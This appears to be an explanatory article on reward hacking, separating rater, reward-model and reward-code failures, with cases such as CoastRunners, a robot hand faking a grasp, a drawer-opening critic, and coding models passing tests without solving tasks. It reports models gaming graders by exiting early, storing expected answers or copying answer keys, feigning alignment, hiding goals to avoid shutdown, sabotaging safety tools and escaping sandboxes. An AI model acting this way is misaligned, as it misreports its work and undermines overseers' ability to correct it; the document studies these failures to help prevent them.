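# Gaming vague approval criteria, learned reward models and reward code: how the three failures differ

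## How a training reward is built and where it can go wrong

Reward hacking occurs when a model's training reward rises without a matching improvement in the quality the developer wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model tries something, receives a number for the attempt (the reward), and then changes so that high-reward attempts become more frequent. The method includes no check on what the reward measures, so training still raises the reward when it measures the wrong thing.

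Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, obtain this number in several ways, each with its own weak point. The people who judge outputs may approve bad work. A neural network that imitates those people may give high scores to work they would have rejected. A program that computes the reward may contain a bad rule. Much of the literature does not distinguish these failures. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses one term for a model that learns to please "the reward model or human evaluators". *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the exploitation of imperfect reward models and then lists code exploitation among its forms, although a coding reward may not involve a reward model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a broader definition,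 which covers any measured objective that a model improves "by exploiting omissions or artifacts". This definition includes all three failures but doesn't help a developer identify what to repair.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks for which nobody can write down what makes an output good. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is the correct one, but a reader can prefer one of them. RLHF collects many such preferences and turns them into a reward.

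Developers start with a language model trained to continue web text and fine-tune it on questions and answers so that it responds to instructions. They then show people pairs of outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. In the last step, the language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model rather than a person scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

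A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer produces a single score, r, for a prompt and an answer. Training fits the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. When one leads by 1, it predicts that people will choose that answer about 73% of the time, and when one leads by 2, about 88%. For every comparison in the data, training lowers −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, and a single score of 0.9 has no meaning until someone fixes a scale.

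The reward model has learned from a limited sample of outputs, mostly the kind that the language model produced before reinforcement learning began. Elsewhere its scores are extrapolation. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that these unreliable regions are exactly where training tends to carry the language model. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Instead of the score alone, the algorithm maximises

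E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model as it was at the start, and β sets the strength of the charge. KL divergence measures how far the two distributions of outputs lie apart. To estimate it, the developer samples answers from π and averages log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer). An answer that has become about 148 times more probable than it was at the start adds 5 to that average, since e⁵ ≈ 148. The penalty thus falls hardest on outputs that the starting model would almost never have written. Without it, according to Casper and colleagues, language models under reinforcement learning often end up writing nonsense.

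However, the penalty contains no information about quality, so it doesn't correct the reward model's blind spots. It only limits how far the model can move into them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) deliberately over-optimised against learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, quality was no better with the penalty than without it, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. They were measuring the decline caused by over-optimisation, which is training past the point where intended quality starts to fall while the training reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on the examples it has seen and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model really has improved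 at what the reward measures, but that no longer matches the intended goal.

A developer can optimize against a reward model without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected outputs follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary outputs, and the KL divergence between the two is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning typically produces a far larger divergence for a similar gain in score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly two different methods have optimized. Both methods select whatever scores highest, including answers that score well only because of a mistake in the scoring.

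### Rubrics and code in place of comparisons

Comparisons are expensive, and "which is better?" is a loose question. One alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output should meet, often written afresh for each prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Under its hard rules, the output must list exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period; under its softer principles, it should use engaging language and leave out irrelevant detail. In another template he reproduces, a language model writes 7 to 20 items for a science question, with weights of 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. A language model, called a verifier, then grades the output against the rubric, which a model may well have written too. Training on rubrics graded by a language model has spread since late 2024 because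 it extends reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer.

When an answer can be checked, developers can replace the learned reward model with ordinary code that, for example, compares the final number in a maths solution with the answer key or runs a submitted program against a set of tests. Lambert and his co-workers named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when they built Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, and used it on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the method on a large scale to train its reasoning model R1, then finished with a round that combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences. Several kinds of reward can therefore shape a single model, and its behaviour alone won't always show which one caused a problem.

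Developers are again using code to compute rewards, although Casper and colleagues say one advantage of RLHF is that it can reduce reward hacking compared with rewards that people specify by hand.

### Splitting the error

Three quantities help to locate a fault. Intended quality, R*, is what the developer really wants from an output, as careful experts with enough time would judge it. The judgement, R_human, is the verdict that people reach when they apply the approval criterion (the question, instruction or rubric in front of them) under the actual rating conditions; for a written rubric it is the score that a faithful application would give. The training reward, R_train, is the number that the algorithm actually maximises. The symbols come from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of raters who approved more wrong answers after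 training. Adding and subtracting R_human divides the total error in two:

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

The first bracket is the scorer's error in imitating its judges, and the second is the judges' own error. Suppose a reward model, the original raters and a panel of experts all score two answers from 0 to 1. One answer repeats a rare phrase that happens to inflate the reward model's score. The other is fluent and confident but contains a mistake that takes an hour to find.

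| Answer | R_train | R_human | R* | R_train − R_human | R_human − R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a phrase that inflates the score | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Confident, with a hidden mistake | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The total error is 0.6 in both rows. For the answer with the repeated phrase, most of the error is the gap between the reward model's score and the raters' judgment. Having the raters judge more outputs like this one and retraining the reward model on their verdicts should lower the score towards 0.4. The same steps would do almost nothing about the hidden mistake, because the raters would approve the answer again and the reward model would correctly learn that they approve of it.

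The arithmetic needs all three scores on a common scale, and reward models don't provide one. To compare reward models, Gao and colleagues had to shift each one's scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and then rescale them. Wen and colleagues' scores were easier to compare because they recorded both correctness and human approval as 0 or 1. When there is no obvious common scale, it is often enough to check which of two answers the reward model, the raters and the experts each rank first. If only the reward model's ranking differs, the reward model is probably at fault. If its ranking matches the raters' but not the experts', the problem started with the raters.

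Even with a good scale, the errors in the two brackets can cancel. Scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 give a total error of zero, although the raters are badly wrong and the reward model has failed to copy them. One rater's verdict is also a poor estimate of R_human, so the middle number has to be an average over several people. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, some between pairs of raters and some between raters and researchers.

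### Approval, reward-model and reward-code failures

An approval failure occurs when the training reward matches the judgement or rubric it follows, but that judgement or rubric departs from intended quality. Sometimes the criterion leaves something out. Casper and colleagues note that raters who must pick text satisfying certain constraints can come to favour evasive answers with little substance. A plausible explanation is that the instructions specified the constraints but didn't mention substance.

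The form of the question can also leave out information. In an artificial case from the same survey, raters always recognise action A as worth 1. They recognise action B as worth 10 in 40% of examples and take it to be worth 0 in the other 60%. Even by the raters' own valuations, B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that fitted those comparisons perfectly would score A about 0.4 above B. The raters' oversight contributes, but the ranking is reversed because they were asked only which action was better, not by how much.

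Other approval failures occur when the criterion is clear but the judge misapplies it. The question "Does this summary contain errors?" leaves little out, but Casper and colleagues report an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. An incomplete criterion needs better wording, since extra time only lets raters apply it more carefully, but better wording won't help a rater who can't find the errors. Casper and colleagues think that mistakes from haste or boredom can be solved within RLHF, but that no refinement of RLHF will fully overcome people's inability to evaluate hard tasks.

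A reward-model failure occurs when a learned scorer rewards outputs that would be rejected under the judgement or rubric it stands in for. This can happen even when every training label is right, because many scoring functions fit the same comparisons but give different scores to outputs that nobody has compared. Learned verifiers can fail in the same way. If a rubric requires exactly five artefacts and the verifier passes an answer with four, the rubric was sound and the verifier was wrong. When human raters make a comparable slip, it is an approval failure instead, because the reward model is meant to copy their verdicts. The distinction matters because fixing a reward-model failure takes a better network, while fixing an approval failure takes better judgements.

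Some published cases can't be classified without human judgments that nobody has collected. Wen and colleagues mention a reward model trained on votes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and a language model that learned from it to write long answers of lower quality. If the site's users vote for length at the expense of quality, this is an approval failure. If they vote for good answers, which tend to be longer, and the reward model learned to favor length itself, it is a reward-model failure. The training reward looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require new votes on the language model's long answers.

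A reward-code failure occurs when explicit code rewards outputs that its author, on inspection, would not have wanted to reward. The definition relies on inspection because reward code often imitates no one's judgement. R_human then doesn't exist, so the error can't be split, and the computed reward can only be compared with what the developer wanted. As an exception, Wen and colleagues trained one of their models on a reward that checked two simple tests, which they had chosen to mimic how their raters worked, so that reward can also be compared with human verdicts.

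Reward code can fail because it has a bug. For example, a maths checker meant to read only the final answer might accept a match anywhere in the response, so a model could list twenty numbers and get credit if any of them was correct. Reward code can also fail when the program works as intended but the rule is wrong. An early summarisation system was rewarded using ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. Wen and colleagues recount that the system learned to write barely readable summaries that scored well. The count was accurate, so fixing the problem meant changing the rule rather than debugging the code. A test suite with too few tests fails in the same way, because the code runs every test its author listed but a wrong solution can still pass them all.

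*EvalSafetyGap* reports that existing taxonomies instead sort by type of exploit, such as test-suite exploitation, degraded solutions and manipulation of the environment in which the code runs. These categories describe what the model did and are useful for detection, but the same exploit can have several causes. Degraded solutions, for instance, might result from a lenient rater, a lenient reward model or tests that cover too little.

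### The division that came before

Sorting failures by the stage at which they enter goes back to Casper and colleagues. They divided the problems of RLHF into problems with human feedback, the reward model and the policy (the language model being trained), with a further group for the difficulties of training the reward model and policy together. Approval failures correspond roughly to their problems with feedback, and reward-model failures to those with the reward model.

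The paper's categories match these three failures only loosely. It covers RLHF, so it has no separate category for reward code. It treats reward hacking as a problem of the reward model, but the same passage also notes that reward models reflect human approval rather than human benefit, which is an approval failure. It lists models misleading their raters under feedback. A model that earns high scores by flattery could therefore fall under either feedback or the reward model. Whether the raters themselves would approve the flattering answer determines where it belongs.

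The policy problems have no counterpart among the three failures, because they can occur when the reward is right. Casper and colleagues describe models that receive correct rewards throughout training but still learn a wrong goal, because it always accompanied the right one. Since the rewards are correct, R_train equals R* on every training output and both brackets are zero. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, and the difference appears only in deployment, where they lead to different behaviour. Bad behaviour in a released model is therefore not enough to show that its reward was faulty. Showing that requires examining the outputs that training rewarded.

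## A boat race scored by a game and a robot hand judged from video

Most people who play the computer game CoastRunners try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when they trained an agent with those points as its reward.

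The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and kept turning in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players. According to OpenAI, this was more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. A better learning algorithm would not have brought the boat back to the race, because the loop earned more.

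The game code had no bug. The boat hit the targets, and the game awarded the points its rules prescribe. Clark and Amodei had put CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games because they assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race, and that assumption was wrong. Hesse, Schulman and colleagues, who built a later OpenAI game platform called Gym Retro, show an agent that does exploit a bug, slipping through the walls of a level to get a higher score. Repairing the walls would stop that agent, but even a perfect implementation of the CoastRunners scoring rule would have given the boat the same points.

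The agent's reward may also have passed through a learned component. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the platform behind these experiments, a small neural network read the on-screen score of Flash games and passed it on as the reward. The announcement doesn't name CoastRunners. Hesse and colleagues later wrote that Universe's environments were often unreliable, partly because they detected the state of the game from the screen. Even if CoastRunners used this network, misread digits don't explain the loop, since a network that read every digit correctly would have passed on the same high score.

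CoastRunners is a reward-code failure in which the program correctly implements the wrong rule. The "author" whose wishes count here is the developer who adopted the code as a reward. The game's makers wrote its scoring for human players and may have been happy with it.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind review that draws on about 60 collected examples, blame poorly designed reward shaping. Shaping gives an agent rewards along the way so that it can learn a distant goal more easily. It can change which behaviour is best unless it is potential-based, which means that every state s has a value Φ(s) and a move from s to s′ earns

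γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, a loop that ends where it began earns exactly zero. If Φ measured progress towards the finish, circling in the lagoon would have been worthless, whereas the game's targets paid out again on every lap. The diagnosis fits the mechanism, although by OpenAI's account the points were the game's own scoring and not a supplement that developers had added to a reward for finishing.

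Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. All three change what the agent learns from and leave the game as it is. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. They didn't report testing this, but it is plausible because anyone watching the boat can see that it isn't racing.

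### A grasp that only looked like one

Half a year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described an RLHF method that relied on human feedback alone. People compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the researchers kept collecting comparisons as the agent changed. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

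The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also describes a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. On video it appeared to be grasping the object, which fooled the people judging the clips.

The false grasp was an approval failure rather than a reward-model failure, even though a neural network supplied the reward. The raters approved the grasp, so a perfect copy of their judgement would have rewarded it too, and more comparisons filmed from the same angle would mostly have confirmed the error. The criterion was clear enough, but the raters couldn't apply it correctly with the view they had. The published evidence is only qualitative, since OpenAI shows an animation but doesn't report how many clips misled the raters.

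OpenAI responded by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier for the raters to judge. It reports that this addressed "this particular problem" but gives no figures. The lines did not help raters catch errors unrelated to depth. For example, a rater might still approve a grip that looks firm but would slip once the arm lifted the object. OpenAI also warns more broadly that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

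Christiano and colleagues also report a failure that would not have happened if the reward model had copied the judgement perfectly. In one test on the video game Pong, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The comparisons were sound because they came from the game's real score, but the reward model extrapolated badly to play it hadn't seen. New comparisons during training are the right remedy for this kind of failure. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish poor generalisation by the reward model from inaccurate human feedback, which is their explanation for the robot hand. They suggest additional feedback to correct attempts to exploit the reward model's inaccuracies. For the hand, that would work only if the feedback came from raters with a better view.

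There is a formal version of this argument. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees observations o rather than the full sequence of states s. The rater forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened and compares clips by their expected value under that belief. If the observations are a fixed function of the states, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns

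G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

up to a constant, where G is the true value and the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the rater considers possible. The best policy under G_obs is the one whose behaviour looks best, and unlimited data won't change that.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a false one 0, and that raters who see fingers overlapping the object are 80% sure it is a grasp. Real and false grasps then both have a learned value of 0.8, so training can settle on whichever is easier to produce. If depth lines make raters 95% sure that a real grasp is real and 5% sure that a false one is, the learned values become 0.95 and 0.05. Lang and colleagues also explore correcting for the raters' beliefs when inferring the reward, without changing the view. This requires knowing those beliefs, and even then the comparisons are sometimes ambiguous.

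### CriticHack and the wrong drawer

Robot developers increasingly use learned visual critics, networks that score a robot's attempt at a task from camera images and a written instruction. In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a robot policy trains against such a critic. Their main critic, Robometer, receives eight frames from a video and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded.

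In the main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed episode counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. Luo and colleagues took these measurements from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never received. Each training run lasted 40 rounds of 126 episodes. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened (the "completion" reward below). They then ran some of the trained policies on a physical robot without further training.

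| Training reward | Success in simulation (change, points) | Wrong drawer in simulation (change, points) | Success on robot | Wrong drawer on robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, a second critic | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

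In simulation, the starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised both rates by about ten points. The wrong-drawer rate was 9.2 points higher after training on Robometer than after training on completion (95% interval ±3.8 points). The robot results come from 120 trials per row, so their margins are wider, but the 14.2-point difference between Robometer and completion is still clearly above zero.

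Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure hid this weakness because in most failures the robot barely moved anything, which made them easy to recognise. The success rate looked good too, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the problem.

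They also explain why the wrong-drawer failures grew. With a KL penalty, the best attainable policy gives an execution τ the probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the critic's score and β is the strength of the penalty. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the average of all executions. The starting policy's average was 0.32, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so both outcomes grew at the expense of executions that accomplished little. The critic didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. Nor did gentler training solve the problem, because wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its start. In a more restricted set-up with stronger optimisation, one run went from 8 wrong-drawer failures in 64 episodes to 54, while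 successes fell from 12 to 4.

The evidence suggests that the critic was at fault here, not the camera, which was the problem with the robot hand. Luo and colleagues rescored stored frames after changing only the instruction. When the new instruction named the upper drawer, executions that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell almost to zero. Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

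Their repair was to put the drawers that the instruction didn't name back in their starting positions after each execution, render the eight frames again and have the same Robometer score them. The mean score of wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Rendering the frames again without resetting the drawers didn't help. The movement of the wrong drawer was therefore visible in the original frames, and Robometer had counted it as progress.

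The white lines and the re-rendering both changed the images, but the lines gave raters information they lacked, while the re-rendering removed a movement that had caused the critic's error. A faithful judge of "open the middle drawer" would have rejected these executions from the original frames. The drawer task was therefore a reward-model failure, which a perfect copy of that judgement would have fixed. Luo and colleagues expect that people could label the robot trials from video, but they don't report asking anyone to judge the same eight frames.

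Resetting the drawers in this way requires a simulator. For the critic itself, they recommend training examples of a robot performing the right action on the wrong object. They also tried a simpler rule that cancelled the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved more than 1 mm. Successes then fell from 88 to 25 in 512 episodes, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. As in CoastRunners, the program did what the rule specified and the rule was wrong, but here the rule withheld reward from successful attempts.

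The diagnosis is less certain for one version of their second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube while a decoy cube stood nearby. With a decoy of almost the same red, Robometer training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in one arrangement and eliminated them when the cubes swapped places. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results before training, because Robometer scored stacks made from one of the two positions higher. That preference is Robometer's error, but a person looking at the same frames might also confuse the two reds. Poor visibility can't explain every case, since another learned reward, LIV, increased wrong-cube stacks in all four runs when the decoy was blue. To settle the near-red case, people would have to judge the same frames. If they also approved the wrong cube, Robometer would need a better view as well as better training.

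## Coding models that pass tests without solving the task

Programming looks like a safer training task than a boat race or a robot's grasp because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. The usual check is a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the new code and compare its output with the right answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench uses such tests on problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the code from before the real fix, then writes a change. The change counts as a solution only if all the tests that failed before the fix now pass and all those that already passed still do.

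SWE-bench is an evaluation. To turn a suite like this into a reward, a developer scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 and trains on that number. GRPO, a common algorithm for such training, has the model make several attempts at each problem and rates attempt i against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard problem are honest and fail, while the eighth tricks the grader and passes. The trick gets an A of about 2.65 and each honest attempt about −0.38, so training shifts the model from honest attempts toward the trick. Once all eight attempts use the trick, their rewards are equal and every A is zero, so the model stops learning and keeps using the trick.

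The right fix depends on what the trick exploits. In a grading fault, the tests are sound but the grader mishandles their result. For example, if the grader treats a clean exit as a pass, a program can get full marks by quitting before any test runs. The developer can fix this by requiring proof that every test ran. In a coverage fault, the tests run as written but check too little, so a program can pass by storing the expected answers to the test inputs. More tests help, especially ones the model can't see. In tampering, the model changes something the grader relies on, such as the test file or the rule that decides whether two values are equal. New tests don't help until the developer moves the grader out of the model's reach.

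These are all reward-code failures, and they can happen without the model trying to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that many of the apparent hacks in its data were honest attempts with bugs that the tests had missed. Counting hacks by comparing a weak grader with a strict one therefore overstates the amount of cheating.

### What else a model learned by cheating

The best-known experiment on this kind of failure is Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), which trained a model on exploitable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. *Research note on negated reward hacking* explains that experiments of this design first teach the model about the hacks, either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. Reinforcement learning then rewards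 the model whenever it uses one. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat than of how often a model would start cheating by itself.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, learning to cheat also led the model to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. In one sample, when asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, then gave a harmless answer. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow habit to broadly bad behaviour.

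*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, RLHF safety training on diverse material, and inoculation prompting. The diversity seems to matter, since The Decoder reports that standard RLHF only partly worked. The model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it by chatting would have missed the problem.

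In inoculation prompting, the least intuitive of the three, the developer adds an instruction during training saying that the shortcut is allowed, then leaves it out when the model goes into use. In Anthropic's experiments, models trained under prompts that permitted hacking showed much less misalignment, while strict warnings against hacking increased misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to associate its own behaviour with rule-breaking in general when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has been told that cheating is allowed. Anthropic says it uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks it fails to catch.

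Inoculation does not change the reward, though. The model still earns full marks for problems it hasn't solved, so a developer who wants working code also has to fix the grader.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. They left two exploits open (quitting before the tests ran and storing the expected answers) and hinted at both in the prompt. After training, they averaged ten measures of misalignment for each model. In one test scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in another, it could frame a colleague for a compliance violation.

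In this environment, models that learned to cheat ended up doing so in nearly every attempt. Their misalignment scores rose as the cheating began, reaching between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. Closing the loopholes stopped the cheating and kept misalignment down. Inoculation, which permitted the exploit, did not stop the cheating, but it kept misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

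Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended that view in debate, but after reinforcement learning the four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than the models that had received no inoculation. Part of the difference was present before reinforcement learning, because the documents had already raised scores on the blackmail scenario, but a difference remained when they excluded that scenario. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misbehaviour that they were meant to weaken.

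Other attempts have given mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, studied open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Jose and Stastny note that this study found no measurable benefit from inoculation. That is weak evidence against the method because there was little misalignment to prevent, and a reply in the discussion of the study's post accepts that low misalignment rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much.

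*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether the cheating itself continues after an added instruction is removed from the prompt. Two small Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt while the instruction was present, but almost stopped once it was removed. The result is encouraging for inoculation, but it comes from a deliberately simple arithmetic task.

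In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a larger follow-up at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked third-party systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never launched an unauthorised attack. But they found no self-preservation or sabotage of research in the trained model, and it appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader to satisfy. Its misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 study, where the model sabotaged safety research. The two studies used different models and training, so it isn't clear which difference explains this.

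### Measuring how often models cheat

These experiments were designed to produce cheating, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 existing models cheated on tasks they could have done honestly. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning a dataset, training a small model on it and reporting the model's accuracy. The model being tested works in a sandbox that also holds some of the grading files, which Thaman says is common in public benchmarks. A program outside the sandbox recomputes the right answers, and rule-based checks flag exploits in the log of every command.

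Correctness and honesty are therefore separate scores. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50 MB log for certain identifiers. It found an index belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it. Because the answers were right, neither better tests nor a better reading of the test results would have caught the copying. The developer had left the answers where the model could find them, and the remedy was to remove them.

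Thaman mainly compares two models that DeepSeek built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained network. V3 went through post-training too, with an emphasis on supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating example answers. The two training pipelines therefore differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning, and Thaman calls the comparison observational.

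The comparison between V3 and R1-Zero rests on small numbers. The design implies 275 scored runs per model (240 single steps and 35 chains of steps), and the published intervals fit about 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. The overall difference is credible, because chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The breakdown by task type is harder to accept. Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in each of four task families, but with roughly 69 runs per family, a single exploit would give about 1.5%. Checking the claim that the difference recurs in all four families would require the underlying data.

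Exploit rates rise similarly across OpenAI's models, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which was trained extensively by reinforcement learning to reason. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions, which offered the same exploits but took about 23 tool calls to solve honestly instead of 12, they cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, respectively. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks. A model that doesn't cheat on easy tasks may therefore still cheat on harder ones.

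Thaman then repaired the environment by moving grading behind protected boundaries, removing files the model didn't need, varying the intermediate outputs and verifying each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter grading boundaries alone lowered the exploit rate to 3.8%, the largest effect of any single change. This is good evidence that ordinary engineering removes most of the exploits that current models find. The models were the same before and after, so the result doesn't show that they became less inclined to cheat.

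### Graders that reject good work and pass bad work

OpenAI's audits give some idea of how common faulty graders are, although they cover evaluations and not training environments. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up benchmark, in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In February 2026, it audited 138 of the 500 that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The engineers still found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested.

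The 59.4% of 138 audited problems equals about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not examine the other 362. Most of the errors are the opposite of reward hacking, since the tests reject correct work. This is partly because the audit covered problems that a model had failed. Such an audit can find tests that are too strict but will tend to miss tests that are too lax, because a lax test makes the problem look solved.

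Strict tests could still encourage cheating if a developer trained on them. When every honest attempt scores 0, only attempts that exploit the grader have a positive advantage A, so training reinforces only those. Jose and Stastny deliberately created this situation by making their tests incorrect.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, but later in 2026 it audited that one too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents reviewed 731 tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them (27.4%) broken. Software engineers who reviewed the tasks separately judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

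In this audit, the engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). Training on these tasks would reward incomplete work. Even the higher figure may be too low, because both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

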